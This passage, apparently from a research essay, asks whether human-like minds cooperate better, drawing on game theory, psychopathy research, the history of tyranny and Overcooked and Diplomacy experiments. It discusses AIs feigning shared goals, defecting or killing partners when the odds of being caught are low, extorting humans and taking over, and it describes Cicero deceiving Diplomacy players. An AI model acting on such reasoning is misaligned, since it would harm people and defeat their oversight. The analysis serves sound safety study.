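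These proposals undermine Hanson's conclusion that we don't need to care much what our trading partners want. An AI's values matter even if they don't match ours, because an AI that wants good grades is far easier to satisfy than one that wants the whole universe.

### Cooperating when there is no second round

Some agents can cooperate even if they will never meet again. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if its partner's code differed by one character. A program called FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and defecting otherwise.

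Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here, S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true. S is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and both FairBots cooperate. As long as its proofs are sound, a FairBot never ends up with 0 points. Its partner may be written completely differently, provided FairBot can prove what the partner will do.

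Agents can cooperate with much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues let each player see only one number, which measures how different their strategies are. A player can adopt the rule "cooperate if the number is low enough". If the other player switches to defecting, their strategies become more different, so the number rises and the player using this rule defects too. The researchers proved that this can support cooperation and showed that fairly simple machine-learning systems could learn to cooperate this way.

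Likeness helps here only if it makes the players choose alike. Suppose your partner will make the same choice as you with probability r. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating gets you 3r points on average and defecting gets you r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser could easily match each other's choices that often, even though two humans might not. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare the options this way, since your choice doesn't cause your partner's.

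These agents need either a way to tell what their partner will do or a strong enough connection between their partner's choice and their own. Being human can help with this, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues point out in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) that people who share a culture and a psychology can count on each other to feel shame or guilt about defecting, so a promise can be credible without a court to enforce it.

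An AI that felt no shame couldn't make this kind of promise, and one that felt shame would struggle to convince us, because a shameless AI could say the same words. But developers can inspect an AI's weights and run copies of it in thousands of test situations, which they can't do with a human business partner. They still can't produce the proof FairBot requires of what a large language model will do. The AI would find it even harder to trust us, since it can't inspect its developers and they control most of what it sees.

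### Whether people keep rules because it pays

Matthew Barnett takes up Salib and Goldstein's idea in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024). An AI that its owner can shut down or modify has good reason to pretend that it shares the owner's goals. Barnett argues that an AI with legal rights could instead admit what it wants and bargain for it. He would combine these rights with some controls. In the discussion below the post, he imagines a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities. If it could own property, it could buy paperclips rather than turn to theft or fraud, which would risk imprisonment or deactivation and get it no paperclips in the meantime.

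Byrnes compares the proposal to giving burglars our money so that they no longer have to sneak around at night. However much the law allows, an AI that wants something still forbidden will look for ways to get it without being noticed. The paperclip maximiser can make more paperclips if it can own property, and perhaps more still if it can also start a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. Byrnes imagines an AI that could expect to double its wealth if it caused the deaths of some incompetent human business partners, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so it might well take the risk.

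Barnett replied that people with different aims usually live together peacefully, and cited the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Fighting harms both sides, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to war. Fearon therefore attributes wars between rational opponents to failures of bargaining, not to different values alone. Byrnes answered that the settlement might amount to extortion. If AIs could together destroy us with little loss to themselves, we might agree to give them nearly everything, and our share would shrink as they became stronger.

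This assumes that AIs would act together. Salib and Goldstein also treat them as a single player, which makes sense for identical copies with the same goal. But AIs with many different goals might fear each other more than they fear us. Similarly, clever people could in theory band together and rob everyone else, but they rarely think of themselves as one group.

Barnett also expects AIs to have less reason to attack us as we become less powerful. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, and unlike wild animals, humans can negotiate and keep agreements. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to people who simply wanted to use it.

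Barnett and Byrnes disagree most deeply about why people keep rules. Barnett thinks people keep them mostly because breaking them doesn't work. Respect for contracts and property rights isn't innate. Societies adopted these rules because they made cooperation easier, and people came to care about them for their own sake only afterward. When cheating starts to work, it spreads, as it did among students once ChatGPT could do their homework. Barnett therefore expects rational AIs facing similar problems to learn similar norms.

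Byrnes accepts that people learn norms from their culture, but he thinks approval reward makes them want to follow whatever norms they learn. He says it just doesn't occur to him to steal, so he doesn't weigh the profits against the risk of arrest. He suspects that anyone who studied crime as seriously as Barnett has studied economics would find crimes they could commit with almost no chance of getting caught.

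Barnett makes a good case that different aims needn't lead to conflict, and contract law shows that people can learn new ways of cooperating because those ways work. But his account takes enforcement for granted. Schools can respond to ChatGPT with supervised exams partly because most teachers won't sell the answers. Byrnes is right that we can't assume AIs would be like those teachers, and that an AI that only calculates its own advantage will break any rule when the odds are good enough.

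He doesn't establish that only a human-like drive could prevent this. An AI might have the kind of limits on action that Carlsmith describes, or other AIs might watch it closely enough to keep its chances of success low. We can't learn from human history how far incentives alone would work, because nearly everyone in it had social drives as well as something to lose. People with ordinary incentives but unusually weak social drives would be a better test.

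## What humans hostile to society show

Psychopaths are the nearest thing we have to humans hostile to society. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score from interviews and official records. Researchers who study students use questionnaires with statements such as "I often admire a really clever scam." Both methods place people on a graded scale. Most people who score high aren't violent. Psychopaths have human brains and upbringings and face the same courts and employers as everyone else, but other people's feelings matter less to them.

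Psychopaths look like the best evidence that cooperation depends on values rather than on thinking like a human, but they are good evidence only if they think like other people. If they do, and are dangerous only because of what they want, then thinking like a human doesn't make someone safe. But if psychopaths also think differently, they can't show what happens when the same kind of mind has different values.

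### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a custom, but most people would call hitting the waiter for no reason wrong whatever the custom was. Early studies suggested that adult psychopaths miss this difference and judge both acts equally forbidden. Some researchers concluded that nobody can understand morality without normal emotions.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) reports how 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 healthy men, answered 21 moral dilemmas. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal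 harm, and their answers didn't differ significantly. The psychopaths also rated keeping promises and not stealing about as important as the others did. They gave these ordinary moral answers despite having flat emotional responses. In a separate stress test, their level of cortisol, a stress hormone, didn't rise significantly, while the other groups' levels did.

Fourteen psychopaths are too few to show that there is no difference. For groups of 14 and 35, the gap between two averages has a standard error of

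√(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations.

The researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. This could be chance or a real difference that the sample was too small to confirm.

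Cima and colleagues also asked participants whether they would do the act, which is a different question from whether it is right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021), a paper on the subcomponents of psychopathy, cites studies that linked psychopathy to choosing the harmful act for the greater good, but not to judging that act right. This supports the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. It also means that asking what they would do should have revealed a difference, so the null result is harder to interpret than it looks.

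In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 offenders to sort acts into moral wrongs and breaches of custom, because an offender who wanted to impress them might otherwise call everything terrible. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist didn't predict how well the offenders did, though those with worse scores on its emotional part did do worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. The researchers had told the offenders that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, and Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this made the task easier. A clever psychopath might sort the acts correctly by remembering how other people talk about them, much as a language model could.

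Other researchers have found differences in moral judgment by asking different questions. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that trolley dilemmas test abstract principles and miss what people think about causing distress. It asked about fear and physical harm separately and found that psychopathy did affect moral judgment. In the online study reported in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), some Americans said what they found acceptable and others said what society would. Psychopathy seemed to affect both answers. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?* reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits reason abnormally about a wider range of moral questions than adults do. It suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that people may get better at saying what others want to hear.

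Most adult psychopaths therefore seem to know roughly what other people consider wrong, though perhaps less well than the title of Cima and colleagues' paper suggests. On this point they resemble the genie who knows what we value but doesn't care about it.

### How psychopaths play the prisoner's dilemma

People can know the rules and still break them, so researchers have also had psychopaths play the prisoner's dilemma. Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, compared criminal psychopaths from high-security psychiatric hospitals with healthy adults. The psychopaths earned more, and their odds of defecting were 7.86 times as high. If healthy adults defected 30% of the time, for example, psychopaths would defect about 77% of the time.

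They may have earned more because their partner was lenient. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 patients and 24 men from the general population. Their partner was a computer that played "tit for two tats", retaliating only after two defections in a row. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects every other round against this partner alternates between 5 and 3, averaging 4, while steady cooperation earns 3. Against ordinary tit for tat, which retaliates after a single defection, the same pattern averages only 2.5, so how much a callous player gains by defecting depends on how soon the partner retaliates.

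Criminals in general don't play this way. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (2021), prisoners cooperated 55% of the time and returned a partner's trust in about two thirds of cases, although those with more psychopathic traits cooperated less. People outside prison can play quite ruthlessly. In *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, Noll, Endrass and colleagues report replicating the result of Mokros and colleagues with bank traders. If traders can play like psychopaths, defecting in a game doesn't prove that somebody lacks a conscience, because they may just see the game as a competition.

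The results for students are weaker. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 30 people from a university while they played 20 rounds with each of two partners. They thought the partners were human, but a computer made the moves. Overall, psychopathy scores didn't significantly predict how often people cooperated. Men with higher scores on one questionnaire did cooperate less and were more likely to defect just after both sides had cooperated, but there were only 15 men. Of the 108 correlations reported between psychopathy and play, 13 were significant, all from one of the two questionnaires. About five would be significant by chance if the tests were independent, which they weren't. This experiment alone therefore doesn't support strong conclusions.

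In a larger comparison, Balbuena and colleagues gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 448 male students, then had 31 from the top quarter and 29 from the bottom quarter play 40 rounds against each other for money. The high scorers were no more likely to defect. Players' odds of defecting were 2.34 times as high if their partner had defected in the previous round. Both groups averaged about 74 points, compared with the 100 each player would have earned if both had always cooperated. A point was worth only one cent, so the stakes may have been too small to tempt anyone.

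These findings may be compatible because people with moderately psychopathic traits choose whom to betray. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais and colleagues (2013) had students talk in small groups before playing a single, unannounced round. The conversation lasted ten minutes, according to Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath*. Students with more callous and manipulative traits were more likely to defect on partners who had interrupted them a lot. They were also more likely to defect on partners with whom they had found no common ground, such as a mutual friend or the same subject of study, and whom they were therefore less likely to meet again.

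This is close to what a purely calculating agent would do, because cooperation is more rewarding when another round is likely. It supports the economists' point that incentives can restrain people who care little about others. It also supports Byrnes's worry, because these students treated people worse when they had less to gain from them. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, by the same team, reports that observers generally failed to guess who would defect, which suggests the students' partners couldn't easily have predicted it either. This counts against a commenter's claim to Byrnes that people read each other too well for insincerity to work, at least among people who have just met.

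*Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* (2017) asked people to imagine dividing money with somebody. Those with more callous traits offered strangers less, even when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. They also tended to offer friends less when the friend had no say. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest a more general lack of fairness that selective betrayal doesn't fully explain.

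Convicted psychopaths aren't always good at pursuing their own interests. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* (2013) describes an experiment in which callous, unemotional psychopaths turned down unfair offers more often than other people did. Turning down an offer costs money, so someone who cared only about money would accept anything above zero. Many psychopaths are also impulsive, and some of the harm they do comes from poor self-control. Byrnes's "ruthless sociopath" would have the callousness without these weaknesses, so real psychopaths are a rather mild version of the AI he fears.

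### Noticing what other people think and feel

Psychopaths may see other people differently from the way we do, although these experiments assume that they only care less about them. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, point out that psychopaths usually do well when researchers ask them to work out what others are thinking. In ordinary life, most of us register what other people can see and know without being asked or trying to, and Drayton and colleagues found that psychopathic people fail to do this automatically.

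*Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* describes a common test of automatic perspective-taking. You look at a picture of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls and report how many dots you can see. Sometimes the figure can see the same number as you, and sometimes a different number. If you take longer to answer when the numbers differ, you have probably taken in the figure's view without meaning to. The slowing may also be partly because the figure draws your attention to certain dots, as an arrow pointing at them might.

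Harma Meffert and colleagues reported a similar pattern for empathy in 2013. The brains of psychopathic offenders responded less than other men's to films of hands touching or hurting each other, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked the offenders to empathise. The offenders seemed able to empathise, but not to do so automatically.

Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) summarises a finding that when highly psychopathic offenders imagined other people in pain, activity increased in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward. Some of them may therefore find others' pain rewarding. But the region is also involved in motivation and pursuing goals more generally, so its activity doesn't prove that they enjoyed imagining the pain.

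Rilling and colleagues also suggested that most people have to override a feeling to defect, while people high in psychopathy have to make an effort to cooperate. Students with low psychopathy scores showed more activity in a brain area linked to emotional decisions when they cooperated, while students with high scores relied more on an area linked to deliberate control. But this evidence comes from the same 30 people, and the difference in the emotional area appeared only when they played with a partner from their own team.

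If these findings hold up, psychopaths seem to have ordinary concepts but differ from other people in both their drives and what they automatically notice. That makes them an imperfect example of the same mind with different values. The two differences may be connected, because people who don't care how others feel have little reason to notice it habitually, which then gives them fewer chances to care.

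This partly supports the view that cooperation depends on social drives. Psychopaths can have concepts of other people's emotions and still fail to use them at the right moment, a failure that Byrnes's plan for a machine tries to prevent. They are therefore good evidence against relying on human-like concepts to make an AI cooperate, but they provide little evidence that it could do so without human-like drives.

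### Tyrants and the people who obeyed them

Psychopaths are too rare to have carried out most of history's organised cruelty. In 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion of about 500 men ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. He said that the older men could step aside if they didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen men accepted the offer at first. If one man in a hundred is a psychopath, the battalion would have had about five. Nearly all the killers must have had more or less ordinary social drives, and many had families they loved.

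Those drives may have helped cause the killings. A policeman who refused to shoot risked looking weak to his friends and leaving the shooting to them. If Byrnes is right about approval reward, it pushed these men to shoot, because they cared about their friends' approval and not their victims'. Tyrants can also feel sympathy for only some people. Rudolf Höss, for example, lived with his wife and children beside Auschwitz, the camp he ran.

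These people are therefore better examples of human-like minds hostile to others than psychopaths are. They had human concepts and drives, and behaved in ways that humans often have. They show that social drives aren't enough for cooperation, because those drives may not extend to everyone. An AI that felt warmly towards its developers, or towards other AIs, could still treat everyone else terribly.

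The leaders may be less typical than their followers. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people, by which they mean those high in traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism, are a serious danger when they gain power. Ruthlessness can help somebody rise, so such people may be more common among rulers than in the population. If a fraction s of people are malevolent and each is k times as likely as anyone else to become a ruler, then the malevolent share of rulers is

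ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If s is 1%, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent with k at 10, and about a third with k at 50. Most rulers would not be malevolent even under selection this strong, but a few malevolent rulers can do enormous damage.

### Takeover by a human or by an AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, argued in 2025 that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Developers train AI systems to be considerate, while a person willing to seize absolute power is likely to be worse than the average person.

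But the same reasoning applies to the AI. If it has taken over against its developers' wishes, their training has failed in at least one important way, so we can't assume that its good behaviour in other respects is real. We would be comparing an unusually bad human with an AI whose training went wrong, and we know much more about bad humans.

The comparison also depends on what we fear, because human drives make some kinds of good future more likely and some kinds of cruelty too. Most dictators want subjects, admirers and heirs, so they have reasons to keep some people alive. An AI with very strange drives might want none of these. But a sadist with unlimited power might keep people alive to hurt them, which could be worse than a universe of paperclips.

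Even well-meaning people could want incompatible things. Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both have human bodies and genes, and they often think in the same style and read the same blogs. In daily life, both would tell you to give to charity. But if they had unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians might empty it of anything that can suffer.

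This is a cleaner case of similar minds with different values than psychopathy is, because the two people may differ in little except a principle. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would treat each other far better than a paperclip maximiser would. But he suggests that we should hesitate to judge anyone by what they would do as a superintelligent dictator, because our present way of living together is partly designed so that we never find out what that is.

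### Whether fear of AI is fear of outsiders

Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are really reacting to how AIs differ from humans. They fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to kill people or to want a worthless future. Hanson disputes both. He thinks developers will make AIs that think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain humans. If he is right, the extra fear is a prejudice in favour of our own group.

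Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously, because people have often assumed that others meant them harm when they were only different. But some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you have good reason to keep him away from your children. Carlsmith writes that "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check." He also notes that many of the people most worried about AI would gladly care about a conscious machine's welfare, and don't mind that it is made of silicon.

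He thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs that fit into the economy share our values. The psychopathy experiments are a reason to agree with him. A manipulative employee can fit into an office very well without revealing what he would do if he no longer needed the job. Hanson also assumes that the law will still bind AIs once they have most of the power.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about future humans harder to dismiss. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and Hanson doesn't think careful reflection caused most of the change. Our descendants might want things that would horrify us even if we understood them fully. Anyone who would control an AI's values to prevent this has a similar reason to control our descendants' values, and most of us are uncomfortable with that. Carlsmith's first reply is that the Greeks might have welcomed some of the changes. If Aristotle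 could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This reply works only if values change for something like good reasons, which Hanson denies.

The dispute shows that knowing a mind is "different from us" is not enough to justify fear or trust. We need to know whether it differs in how it thinks or in what it is willing to do to other people.

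### People who think differently and mean no harm

Many autistic people find it hard to pick up hints or read a stranger's expression, but this doesn't make them hostile to society. A psychopath may notice that you are upset and not care, while an autistic friend may not notice but care a great deal once you tell them.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, though they usually regard the misunderstanding as the autistic person's problem. He called this mutual misunderstanding the "double empathy problem". If people predict each other by using their own minds as a template, we would expect both groups to predict each other badly when their minds differ.

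Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. The story lost detail faster in chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people than in chains made up of only one group. But when the researchers repeated the experiment in 2025 with many more participants, the mixed chains did about as well as the others. The larger study is better evidence, so it seems that people who think differently can pass on information effectively, at least when the task is clear and everyone is trying to help.

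The example of autistic people shows that people can cooperate without reading each other in the same way. This is encouraging for cooperation between unlike minds, but it is limited evidence about AI, because autistic people have human bodies and childhoods, and want friendship, fairness and safety as other people do. A mind with none of the drives that most humans share might still be unable to cooperate.

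### Where the comparison with humans breaks down

Every hostile human in these examples lived among people who could resist him. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. The figure probably overstates how well the law catches psychopaths, because the standard checklist counts criminal history towards the diagnosis. Even so, most people who score high on the checklist have to live with courts, employers and neighbours who can punish them.

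Societies also cope with psychopaths more easily because there are few of them. Balbuena and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups with a higher share of psychopathic players cooperated less. Badly motivated AIs might not be rare, because developers could run many copies of the same one.

A tyrant has more power than a psychopath with an office job, but he still depends on others. Hitler couldn't have murdered millions of people without police, clerks and train drivers, any of whom might have refused. Tyrants also die. Soon after Stalin died in 1953, his successors released large numbers of prisoners. An AI that could do the work of the police and clerks wouldn't need their cooperation, and its rule wouldn't be limited by a human lifespan.

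Carlsmith therefore suggests that AI safety is partly about the balance of power. Humans have never all wanted the same things, and shared norms are only one reason we mostly leave each other alone. A commenter on his essay makes a similar point about population growth. Each new person has values that differ somewhat from yours and slightly reduces your share of power, but you probably aren't worse off for living among eight billion people instead of 800 million. The commenter adds that this could change if the newcomers were AIs that were warlike or united against humans.

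Carlsmith doesn't find the balance of power very comforting, because AI might disrupt it. Having many competing AIs also wouldn't help much if none of them cared about us. He thinks people who want a good future need enough power to protect it, but they don't need to rule everyone else.

These limits affect the reassuring examples as much as the frightening ones. Most people have never had the chance to take whatever they wanted with no one able to stop them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with that chance. If an AI were exactly as decent as the average person, we would still know little about how it would act, because it would be in a situation where we have hardly ever seen average people.

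## Experiments on whether human-likeness helps AI systems work with people

Researchers can build AI systems that differ in little more than one respect, which they can't do with people. They can train one program on records of human play and another without any, give both the same task, and see which one people work with better. They can also compare the concepts of many AI models with human concepts, and check whether the models with more similar concepts learn better. These experiments study likeness in behaviour and concepts, but none of them gives a machine human drives.

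### Cooking with a partner that expects a copy of itself

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Both then receive 20 points. The chefs can't talk, and they easily get in each other's way.

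Researchers had trained the best game-playing programs of the time by self-play, in which a program starts by moving at random and improves by reinforcement learning over many games with a copy of itself. This worked extremely well for competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues expected it to fail in a cooperative game, because a partner's mistakes hurt the program, whereas an opponent's mistakes help it. Suppose a program competing against you would score 3 if you played perfectly. It might score 7 if you blundered. But if the program is on your side, it might choose a plan that earns you both 8 if you do your part perfectly and only 1 if you don't.

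Two copies of a program can also settle on conventions that nobody else understands. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, programs trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that their partner's newest card was playable, which a human partner would not know.

Carroll and colleagues built an alternative in three steps:

1. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens.
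2. They trained a program to predict what a person would do next in any given situation. This is called behaviour cloning.
3. They trained another program to score as many points as possible alongside the clone. It started with self-play, and the clone gradually took over from its copy.

They then paired each of 60 people with one kind of program. The program that had trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play programs usually moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated humans, probably because real people learned to work around the program's habits.

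The most human-like program was a clone that simply copied human moves, but in the simulated tests it was a worse partner than the program that had trained with such a clone. In some kitchens, people even scored more with the trained program than with another person. Accurate expectations of what a person would do helped the program, and it could have these without behaving like a person, just as a nurse can anticipate which instrument a surgeon will want without being able to operate.

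Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation. Their clone behaved rather erratically, so training with it might just have taught the program to cope with a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Training partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested something close to this explanation with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different random start so that the programs would develop different habits. They saved three versions of each: one untrained, one that had reached half its final score, and one fully trained. This gave them 96 partners of varied skill. They then trained a new program to do as well as possible with any of these partners. The partners no longer learned, so the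 new program had to adapt to them.

In one-minute games with several kinds of partner, 114 people served more soup with this program than with any other, including one trained with a human clone. They also preferred it, though only narrowly over the clone-trained program. If people had no real preference between those two, a difference this large would appear by chance slightly less than 5% of the time (p = 0.047). The comparison may be a little unfair, since Strouse and colleagues' clone had learned from less human play than the one in the 2019 experiment.

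Training only with experts apparently doesn't prepare a program to work with beginners. Without untrained and half-trained partners in its training, the program and a simulated human delivered 4.7 dishes per game instead of 10.6.

Learning to work with varied partners also made the program more human-like in one way, even though no human took part in its training. It used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other programs strongly preferred one.

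Human data did seem to affect how people felt about their partners. Strouse and colleagues also trained a group of 32 programs that learned by playing with each other. People served about as many dishes with a program from this group as with the clone-trained one, but clearly preferred the clone-trained one. That preference might matter to somebody who has to work with a machine every day, even if the output is the same.

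A program trained with partners of varied skills and habits may still fail with a person who has different wishes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, and a person who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. A program trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignored this and mixed onions into the tomato soup, which made it worthless, probably because every partner it had trained with pursued only the highest score. Strouse and colleagues, who developed Fictitious Co-Play, acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that a program will respect its partner's preferences or welfare.

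Later programs have done better still. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with programs including one trained on several different conventions. On average, they scored higher with this program than people did with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The paper attributes this partly to the program discovering several human-like conventions by itself, and partly to its coping better when people departed from them. The study is small and the result is borderline, but it agrees with the earlier studies. Researchers still use the game, and for *CooT* (2025), participants cooked with seven different programs in each of three kitchens.

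So people can cooperate well with a program that has never learned from a human. But a kitchen with two chefs is small enough for varied training partners to cover most of what a person might do. That may not be possible in more complicated settings.

### Diplomacy and incompatible conventions

Diplomacy is much more complicated. Seven players control countries on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 of them wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. They often need each other's help to attack. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. Since only one player can win, allies eventually have reason to turn on each other. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls the game "a mix of teamwork and betrayal". In the "no-press" version,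 players can communicate only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, which is purely competitive, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after the researchers corrected for luck. It did less well in the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3%. One DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of a program that had learned from human games, and one copy of that program scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. Each program therefore scored lower against six copies of the other than it would have averaged against six copies of itself.

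This could be because DORA's mind was too unlike a human one, but different conventions could also explain it. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA with the same design, learning method and goal, but from a different random start. When one copy of either version played against six of the other, it scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which version was alone. The two versions couldn't work together, apparently because they had learned different conventions, just as two careful drivers with similar minds can crash if one learned to drive on the left and the other on the right.

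This result is evidence against the idea that learning in similar ways is enough for coordination. It also suggests that some of the difficulty people and machines have in working together is fairly superficial, because an agent can learn a new convention without changing its goals.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep a program close to human conventions while it learned to play better than the people it had learned from. They first trained a model on human games to give the probability, τ, that a person would take each action. The program then chose its own probabilities, π, to maximise

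u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is the score the program expects and λ sets how much the penalty counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program departs from human play. It is

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)],

added up over every possible action a. It is zero if the program plays exactly as the model predicts people would, and becomes large if the program often does things that people hardly ever do.

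For a single decision, the best compromise is to choose each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.5. If λ is 1, the program chooses B only about 15% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the penalty matters less and the program chooses B about 94% of the time.

The resulting program, Diplodocus, predicted the other players' moves using a range of λ values, some high enough to keep the predictions close to human play. For its own moves after the first turn, it used a λ of only 0.0001, which left it mostly free to choose better moves than human-like play would give. As in the kitchen, the successful program had a good model of human behaviour but didn't simply copy it.

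Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans knew that one of the other players was a program but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. The standard errors were about 4 points for Diplodocus and 3 for DORA, so the 14-point gap between DORA and the better version is nearly three times its own standard error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. Staying close to human play seems to have helped. But DORA's score was also close to the average of 14.3%, so it was still a mediocre player among humans even with its non-human conventions.

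Another program, which had simply learned the best response to a human clone, averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus's score to show which was better. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Meta's Cicero (*Science*, November 2022) combined similar planning with a language model so that it could negotiate in English. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy. Its developers had tried to make it honest, but Peter Park and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it still deceived people. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack through the North Sea, promised England that it would defend that sea, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Human-like language and planning made Cicero better at working with people,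 but also better at deceiving them. Researchers have since trained other language models for Diplomacy, including *DipLLM* (2025).

### Repeated games with people

In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, each player can gain by cheating, so these games come closer to testing cooperation in the full sense. Jacob Crandall and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in a variety of repeated games, a fairly simple algorithm cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. It switched between strategies depending on how well they were working, and sent short messages such as proposals and threats. When players could send messages, two copies of the algorithm cooperated more than two people did, largely because the copies kept their agreements and people often broke theirs.

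This algorithm is a better example than the honeyguide of a mind unlike ours that cooperates even though it could gain in the short run by defecting. It had neither human concepts nor human drives. But the games were repeated, so a partner could retaliate, and the designers had chosen an algorithm that tended to be loyal. The result shows that incentives and a suitable design can produce cooperation in a small game, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it could take everything at once.

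The human can also be the one who cheats. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play several such games with either another person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and exploited it more. Most of us presumably feel less guilty about cheating a machine. An AI that seemed more human might be treated better, but that would be because of how people felt about it, and it wouldn't show whether the AI deserved their trust.

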